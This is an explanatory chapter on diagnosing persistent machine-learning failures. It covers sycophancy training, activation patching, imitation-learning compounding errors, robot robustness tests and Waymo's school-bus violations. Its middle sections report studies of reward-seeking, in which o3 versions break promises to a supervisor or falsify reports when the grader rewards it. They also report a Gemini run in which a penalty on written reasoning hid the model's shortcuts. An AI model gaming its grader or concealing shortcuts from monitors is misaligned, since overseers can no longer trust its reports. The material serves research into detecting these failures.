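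Ranking accuracy doesn't show what a model will write, so a team with a persistent failure should also examine the model's own answers. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot agrees with 40% of users' mistakes, using the words "You're right" for 30% and other words for 10%. After DPO training against "You're right", those rates are 2% and 26%. Use of the phrase has dropped by 93%, but total agreement has fallen only from 40% to 28%. To detect this with a paraphrase test, the team rewords both the prompts and the bad answers, checks whether the model gives the reworded bad answers lower probability than it did before training, and grades new answers by meaning. If only the trained wording has become rarer, the team needs comparisons with more varied wording, or an explicit reward model.

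### Following the failure through the network

A probe can show that a corrected model still carries a piece of information, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how much the answer changes.

To use this on the chatbot, a team could write two prompts that differ in one number. In the first, the user says that 17 + 26 is 43, and in the second, 41. The team measures the chatbot's raw score for answering 41 minus its score for 43, so a positive difference means the chatbot favors the mistake. It then reruns the second prompt, replacing the layer 15 activations at the user's number with those from the first run.

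| | User suggests 43 | User suggests 41 | User suggests 41, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −4 | 2 | −2.5 |
| After the correction | −4 | −1 | −3.25 |

Before the correction, the wrong suggestion moves the score by 6, and the patch undoes 4.5 of that, or 75%, so most of the suggestion's influence passes through this place in the network. After the correction, the chatbot favors 43 in both cases, and the failure might look fixed in a test that checks only single answers. But the wrong suggestion still moves the score by 3, and the patch still undoes 75% of that. Training has halved the suggestion's influence, but most of it still passes through the same place, and a more insistent user might get the chatbot to answer 41 again.

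Patching can mislead because it puts the network into a mixed state that ordinary inputs may never produce. When researchers change one part of the network, other parts may also compensate, which makes the changed part look unimportant. The team should average over many pairs of prompts and patch other positions as a control.

A cruder test, which doesn't require a theory of where the mechanism is, is to fine-tune the corrected model on a few examples of the old failure and measure how quickly the failure returns. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that undid safety training with as few as 100 examples. If 50 examples bring a failure back to its old rate, the correction may have been shallow, but the behavior may also just be easy to learn. To tell the difference, the team needs to run the same test on a comparable model that never had the failure. If that model needs 2,000 examples to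 reach the same rate, the corrected model has probably kept most of the old mechanism. It is hard to find such a model for sycophancy, because most language models agree too readily even before fine-tuning. Quick relearning also shows only that the mechanism is still available, while patching can show whether it contributes to the failures that remain.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Sometimes the mechanism is the model's reason for behaving well. A chatbot may correct users because that helps them, or because it has learned that the grader rewards corrections. Both kinds of chatbot give the same answers as long as the grader rewards corrections, so reward alone can't distinguish them. A reward-seeker is a model that adjusts its behavior to what it believes its grader rewards, where a belief is information the model acts on.

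*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for reward-seeking developed by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The test changes what a model believes about its grader and measures whether its behavior changes accordingly. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably either. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

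They therefore teach the belief by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, written as if the claim were true. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions. If $p_1$ is the share of the first copy's programs that use them and $p_2$ the share of the second copy's, the gap in the grader's favor is

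$$p_1 - p_2.$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Gaps in percentage points shrink when a feature is very rare or very common, so the researchers also use the difference in log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A change from 40% to 70% then counts as 1.25, and a change from 1% to 3% counts as 1.12, although the second is only two percentage points.

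An earlier version of the method changed one authority's preference at a time and failed. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority, the models' behavior shifted about as much whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must want them too. Giving two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

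The documents describe what each authority rewards but not how AI models respond, so that a model can't imitate behavior it read about. Each combination of authority and preference has about 4,600 documents, and each copy of the model trains on two such sets, matched in length and tone. Besides graders and users, the authorities include OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The researchers also tested the type of quotation mark and the way a program handles errors, two other neutral choices of coding style.

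#### Results on o3

The main experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow during reinforcement learning, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

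The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

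In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before reading any documents. The early version broke the promise much less often after reading either set. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which is why the gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

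#### How far to trust the measurement

The researchers tested the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat for reward. In the gpt-oss-120b version, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed far less in the other version, based on the open model Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had taken up cheating less strongly.

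The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points. Some of that may be real reward-seeking, and some may come from the documents, since the researchers can't rule out that they favor the grader. Comparing versions of one model is therefore safer than treating a single gap as an absolute measure of reward-seeking. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, and in some of these the models seldom recalled what they had read. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for the released product.

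The method can show whether the correction of a persistent failure depends on what the model believes about the grader. A team could teach one copy of its corrected chatbot that the grader rewards agreement while the developer wants mistakes corrected, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy goes back to agreeing and the second doesn't, the earlier training mostly taught the chatbot what the grader rewards. More training of the same kind may then only make the chatbot's beliefs about the grader more accurate, and the failure can persist wherever it expects a different grader or none.

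Research on newer models also suggests this can happen without any visible sign. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the model was using that representation.

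### A penalty on written reasoning

Written reasoning is also an output, and training can change it without changing the behavior it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

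If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention fell only from 888 to about 801. A team that counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the failure got worse.

In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer took the model's thoughts into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the original run. It doesn't show whether the same penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, which another part of the reward may have encouraged.

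Google cites the run as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It is also a reason to count shortcuts in the work itself when diagnosing failures, for example with hidden tests that a program can pass only by solving the real problem. The team can then compare that count with how often the written reasoning mentions shortcuts. If the mentions fall and the hidden test results don't improve, the correction has changed what the model reports, and its written reasoning has become weaker evidence about the cause of the remaining failures.

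## When conditions of use differ from conditions of training

Distribution shift, the last of the five causes, often comes from a change in the surroundings, as when a robot moves to a new kitchen. In imitation learning, the policy can also cause the shift. Suppose a car that learned from an expert driver drifts slightly toward the edge of its lane. The expert's recordings contain few camera views from there, so the car steers worse than it did in the middle.

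### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much damage this can do. Consider a policy $\pi$ that makes $T$ decisions in a row, and an expert $\pi_E$ whose actions it copies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of one attempt, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the expert's situations in which the policy would act differently. Then

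$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at that step of the expert's runs. After the mistake, the policy may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it fails at every remaining step. Because the $\epsilon_t$ average to $\epsilon$, the extra cost is at most

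$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, so it doesn't rule out failure at every step. A policy that errs 1% of the time and never recovers gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Over 10 steps it gets 0.53 wrong, so a task ten times as long produces about 70 times as many errors. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a second mistake can cancel the first, which lowers the average over 100 steps to about 29.

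The bound is much better if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,T\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. To see why the bound holds, suppose the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the policy one more step changes one decision, which adds at most $u$, and only when the policy errs. Over all $T$ steps, this adds at most $uT\epsilon$.

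If we count only disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1 and the bound is one mistake in 100 steps. If each mistake takes five steps to repair, the bound is 5. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to 100.

### Collecting corrections where the policy goes

To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

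1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also control some of the steps in early rounds, as long as the expert's average share shrinks toward zero.

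DAgger's guarantee requires either a bounded, strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss or a learning method that in some other way comes to do as well, on average, as the best single policy in hindsight. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The $\epsilon$ in the guarantee is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so DAgger can't help when no available policy fits them. For example, a peg-inserting robot without a sense of touch would still err 30% of the time. DAgger is still a sensible procedure for modern robots, but there is no proof that it works for them, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights.

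Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A simple controller learned to steer from screen images by copying a human expert. More laps by the expert didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings didn't show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

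Step 3 is hard for people in practice. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that an expert has to give quick, precise control signals without feeling their effect. Many robotics teams therefore have the expert take over instead, although this leaves the original mistake unlabeled.

### Cues that mislead the policy

Errors compound faster when a policy relies on a cue that its own actions produce. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings of the driver, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The same network trained with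 the dashboard masked has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives well.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues compared policies that received the previous action as an extra input with policies that didn't, on simple control tasks and Atari games. Both kinds used the same networks and demonstrations. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played.

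They found the same pattern in earlier results on simulated driving by Wang and colleagues, who compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A team that chose between these policies by their prediction error would pick the one that crashes almost twice as often.

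As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, and then tried different subsets in the task itself. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, too many to try one by one, so the researchers assumed that each input adds to or subtracts from the reward separately. In two control tasks, the method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. It worked less well when the inputs were mixed together, as they are in raw camera pixels.

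#### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a related failure in a driving simulator, called the inertia problem. The policy received a camera image and the car's speed. Once the car had stopped, it often failed to start again. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and a typical stop lasts 20 seconds. Only one of the 200 stopped frames shows the driver starting off, so a policy that stays put whenever the speed is zero is right on 99.5% of those frames. With that policy, a car that stops once without a good reason may never move again.

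When Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of attempts that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data. In most scenarios, policies trained on 10 hours performed best overall. The extra hours mostly repeated common behavior, which strengthened the link between low speed and staying still.

Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image encouraged it to use visual cues. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Two policies that differed only in their random seed could also fail differently, one colliding more and the other stopping too much, so training runs are worth repeating here too.

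#### Whether the problem is causal

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In de Haan's experiments the policy could observe every relevant variable, so enough data covering every situation would in principle teach it the right behavior. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to limited data or to a network that can't represent the expert's behavior, and say the problem gets worse because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. When they repeated some of the experiments with stronger optimization and different networks, plain copying gave reasonable results.

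The inertia problem fits their account if the additional hours lacked the right situations. But more data isn't always a remedy, even in principle. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller in which one part of the network can reproduce a term of its training target exactly by copying its own input. That shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly, so no number of demonstrations removes it. According to the paper, each known case has needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and researchers haven't shown that any of these fixes works for another case.

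Reward models can also learn misleading cues. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which reward models trained on people's preferences relied on the wrong features, even after large numbers of comparisons.

### When more demonstrations are enough

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the policy can represent the expert's behavior and whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy will reach.

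| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover where it goes? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Enough data gives the right policy | More demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Repeated corrections from the expert |

In the middle regime, let $C$ be the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does. Plain copying makes at most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$ more mistakes than the expert. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $u = 1$ and $C = 3$, this limit is three extra mistakes instead of 100. A simulator can show where the policy goes, so training can give more weight to demonstrations from those places. Accurate weights remove the factor $C$ without further help from the expert. This is impossible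 in the hard regime because there are no demonstrations to reweight.

Many standard tests are easy. With 25 demonstrations, copying scored 3,258 on a simulated hopping robot, where the expert scored 3,554, and 4,605 on a running robot, where the expert scored 4,487. Success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle compounding errors on a real road. The regimes also assume unlimited data. With only a few recordings, a policy that could in principle match the expert may still drift into situations it hasn't learned to handle, so corrections can help in the easy regime too.

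### Robots in slightly changed surroundings

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, many of them succeed over 90% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one feature of the tasks at a time and tested ten models. Three of them did as follows:

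| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |

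Each change leaves the task the same, so the drops show how closely the models depend on their training conditions. The wrist camera, which moves with the hand, made OpenVLA-OFT far less sensitive to the main camera's position. When Fei and colleagues looked at the types of layout change separately, several models coped well with extra objects but failed when the target object moved, which suggests that they had learned to reach for a location rather than for the object.

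A small drop in success rate can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions well, but when the researchers removed the instructions altogether, its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. Rewording had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT mostly because it ignored the instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly concluded that reported scores above 90% largely reflect memorized responses.

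*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such habits to the way large robot datasets combine smaller ones. Suppose one laboratory always films its robot from the left, picking up cups, while another always films its robot from the right, opening drawers. The camera angle then predicts the task perfectly, so a policy can ignore the instruction. Adding more recordings of the same kind would only strengthen the shortcut. Recording both tasks in both laboratories would break it, which fits the earlier finding that new rooms and objects help robots more than repeated demonstrations do.

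Later methods have improved some of these scores more than others. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a frame of reference that depends on what the robot observes, instead of one fixed to the room. It reached 69.7% on LIBERO-Plus with changed viewpoints, 66.0% with changed starting positions and 98.3% with changed lighting. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) substantially reduced failures after visual changes but did not fix the problems with instructions and starting positions.

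Recent models still have this sensitivity. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of the robot model GR00T-N1.7 scored 63.0, 46.0 and 29.0 across three settings of a test that shifts the camera. With paraphrased instructions, it scored between 61.0 and 62.0. Typing errors in the instructions lowered its score to 42.5 in one setting, so this model does seem to use the text.

### Learning from corrections and practice

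Corrections collected during use address part of the problem, and the robot can also learn from its own attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence combines the two. The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the company uses these predictions to judge each action.

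Every step costs 1 point, and failure costs a large additional penalty. If $V(o_t)$ is the predicted total from observation $o_t$ onward and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the advantage of an action is

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25 more. The advantage is $-10 - 25 + 40 = 5$, so the robot is five steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles and the network instead predicts 45 more, the advantage is −15. The policy trains on all the data, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. In use, the robot always gets the positive label, which makes it favor the better actions.

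This helps with the credit assignment problem in takeovers. The value can fall when the original mistake happens, before the expert steps in, so that action can be labeled bad in the training data. The expert's actions are always labeled positive, which assumes that experts correct well.

Amin and colleagues don't rely on corrections alone because an expert taking over from the robot disrupts the task, experts vary in quality, and corrections do little for subtler aspects of performance such as speed. Their full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. A policy gradient method trained on the same robot data did significantly worse, so the gain came partly from how the team used the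 data. The full method combines practice with corrections, so its results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

### The same problem in language models

A language model also creates part of its own input, since each new token depends on the ones it has already written. Ross and colleagues studied a simpler case, a program that reads handwritten words letter by letter and uses its last guess to help with the next. When the previous letter was always correct in training, the program read 83.6% of letters correctly in tests. DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses, raised accuracy to 85.5%. The gain was small, probably because the image of the current letter doesn't depend on earlier mistakes. Qi and colleagues used the same principle to try to repair shallow safety training, with training examples in which an answer begins badly and then changes course.

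For chatbots that also act as agents, the larger gap may be between testing and deployment. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It found no single root cause. It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models, and suggests that updated training environments are responsible. The audits may have missed this severity because the tests differed from actual use, but they may also have included too few situations of the right kind.

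A team could look for such a gap in a sycophantic chatbot by presenting each of 200 factual mistakes in two ways. In one version, a user states the mistake in a short chat. In the other, it appears in the instructions for a long task that the model carries out as an agent. If the model corrects 95% of the mistakes in chat and 60% in the tasks, the correction has not carried over. The team can then add the tools, length and instructions to the chat version one at a time to find out which matters.

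### Testing for a difference in conditions

A team can start by measuring the error rate on held-out examples from the training conditions. If it is high, the team should look at capacity, data or labels first. If it is low there but high on examples from new places or users, the difference in conditions is affecting performance. If it is low on both and the system still fails when it runs by itself, the likely cause is compounding errors or a misleading cue.

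To check for compounding, engineers can compare how often the policy makes wrong choices in situations from an expert's recordings and in situations from its own attempts. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 of each, and the policy is wrong in 1% of the expert's situations and 12% of its own. Its own situations may be harder, so the engineers can train two more copies, one with 500 of the labeled situations from the policy's attempts added to its training data and the other with 500 extra situations from the expert. If the error rate on the other 500 situations from the policy's attempts falls to 3% in the first copy and stays at 11% in the second, the cause was a lack of training on situations like these.

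Engineers can test whether a policy is relying on a misleading cue by changing that cue in the input. If a car won't start at a green light, they can keep the image the same and change only the speed reading from 0 to 5 kilometers per hour. If the policy then accelerates, the speed reading of 0 was keeping the car stopped. As with the robots that ignored their instructions, the team should also change inputs that ought to affect the behavior and check that the behavior changes.

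Changing one factor at a time can miss combinations. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 60% in dim light. If each change independently cut success by a third, both together would leave 40%. Fei and colleagues measure the difference from independence with a covariance, which for success rates $s_{00}$ (no change), $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ (one change) and $s_{11}$ (both) works out as

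$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

If the robot succeeds only 20% of the time with both changes, $\Delta$ is about −0.03. The negative sign means the combination is harder than the separate tests suggest.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Even when a team knows that conditions differ, it still has to decide whether to collect new examples, reweight old ones or add a sensor. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into parts that suggest different remedies. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in training and $Q$ the distribution in use. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the average loss on input $x$ under each set of conditions. They also define a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

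$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The increase in loss is then exactly

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same input, different right answer}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}.$$

Suppose a robot learned to lift boxes and tins in one warehouse and now works in another, which also has bags. The tins in the new warehouse look the same, but they are full and need a firmer grip.

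| | Share in training | Share in use | Shared distribution | Failures in training conditions | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Tins | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Bags | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 60% |

The failure rate is 11% in the old warehouse and 31.5% in the new one. On the shared distribution, it is 12.5% under the old conditions and 17.5% under the new ones. The different mix of boxes and tins therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 20.5 percentage points of increase, the heavier tins for 5 and the bags for 14. Demonstrations with bags are the best first step. More pictures of tins won't show whether they are full, so addressing the heavier tins requires a weight sensor or new labels from the new warehouse.

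Real inputs rarely fall into three clearly separate groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs in use. With equal numbers of each, a training example is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from use, and an example from use by the estimated probability that it came from training. Averages with these weights approximate averages over the shared distribution. The method needs some labeled examples from use, but fewer than training a new model would.

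In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had jobs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The split attributed much of the drop to a difference between the states in how the inputs related to the answers. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. The split pointed to unfamiliar inputs, and adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the data, reweighting the existing examples was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Because the researchers had created these shifts, they could check the diagnosis, but they also knew which remedy to try.

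Separating the loss due to unfamiliar features from the loss due to a changed relation between features and answers can also explain why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues used satellite images to examine a method that makes a network's internal features look alike in training and in use. The method reduced the loss from unfamiliar features, as intended, but increased the loss from the changed relation, and overall accuracy in use didn't improve.

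The policy of a robot or a car affects which inputs it encounters in use, so a new policy needs a new split. The team has to collect inputs from the new policy's own attempts and have an expert supply the right actions, as in DAgger. Otherwise the calculation describes the situations the old policy got into.

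## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: one symptom, several causes

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, even after the company released a software fix. An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. On an ordinary two-lane road, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for it (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo and the school districts have reported no collisions in these incidents. Most of the public documents describe the same failure, but they point to more than one cause.

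### The August release and the November fix

Waymo gave its own explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on December 10. Its software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopping for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

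The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. Between November 5 and 17, they deployed a fix in stages to all 3,067 affected vehicles that gives priority to staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14. The same release contained other improvements around school buses, so a drop in violations wouldn't prove that the new priority was responsible.

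The December recall brought no new software. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher, counts the November update and the recall as two failed fixes, but the recall report describes only that update.

The timing fits Waymo's account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Austin's schools reopened on August 19, the day before the release. After a summer with few school buses on the road, violations would probably have risen that autumn with any software. Waymo says the behavior appeared only with the August release, but gives no earlier rates in its report. To test the explanation, engineers could replay recorded encounters in simulation with each combination of old and new predictions and old and new priorities. If the simulated car passes the bus only when it has the new predictions and the old priorities, Waymo's explanation is right for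 those encounters.

### Violations that the explanation may not cover

On November 20, 2025, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after November 5, when Waymo had said in a letter that software updates were in place, and the district concluded that the updates weren't working (Austin ISD, 2025). But the rollout only began on November 5. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the last of the 19 violations happened on November 14, three days before the rollout ended. The cars in those five cases may have been running either the old or the updated software, and only their software records could show which.

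The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault are also well short of the total. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) says that Atlanta's schools had reported six more cases by mid-November, which makes 25 in the two cities. The recall report therefore doesn't explain at least 13 of them, though Waymo may not have matched every citation to its logs. Atlanta's count also goes back to May, and the August release can't explain a violation from that spring.

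The videos show several kinds of behavior. In Atlanta, cars crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus. In Austin, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, some cars stopped for a few seconds and then drove around the bus, while others passed its first stop arm and halted abruptly beside it. Koopman objects that many of the cars never visibly slowed, which doesn't match the fault in the recall report. The report does cover only cars that were stopping or had stopped. A car that never slows has probably failed at an earlier step, such as detecting the signals.

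Limited visibility may have contributed to the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a car that approached a bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. Waymo told NewsNation's Austin affiliate that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car. But the car also passed the arm that the bus extends from its front to keep children from crossing too close, so it had some sign that the bus was unloading.

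### A wrong answer from a remote worker

In early December, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session with seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. By mid-January the district's count of illegal passes had reached 24, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four between December 11 and January 12. By then, every affected car should have had the November fix.

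The new data may still be useful despite these violations. Engineers have to process such data, train on them, and test and release the result before any car drives differently. In January, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned.

The best-documented violation happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus was picking up students on a five-lane road with no median, in daylight and clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker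 replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

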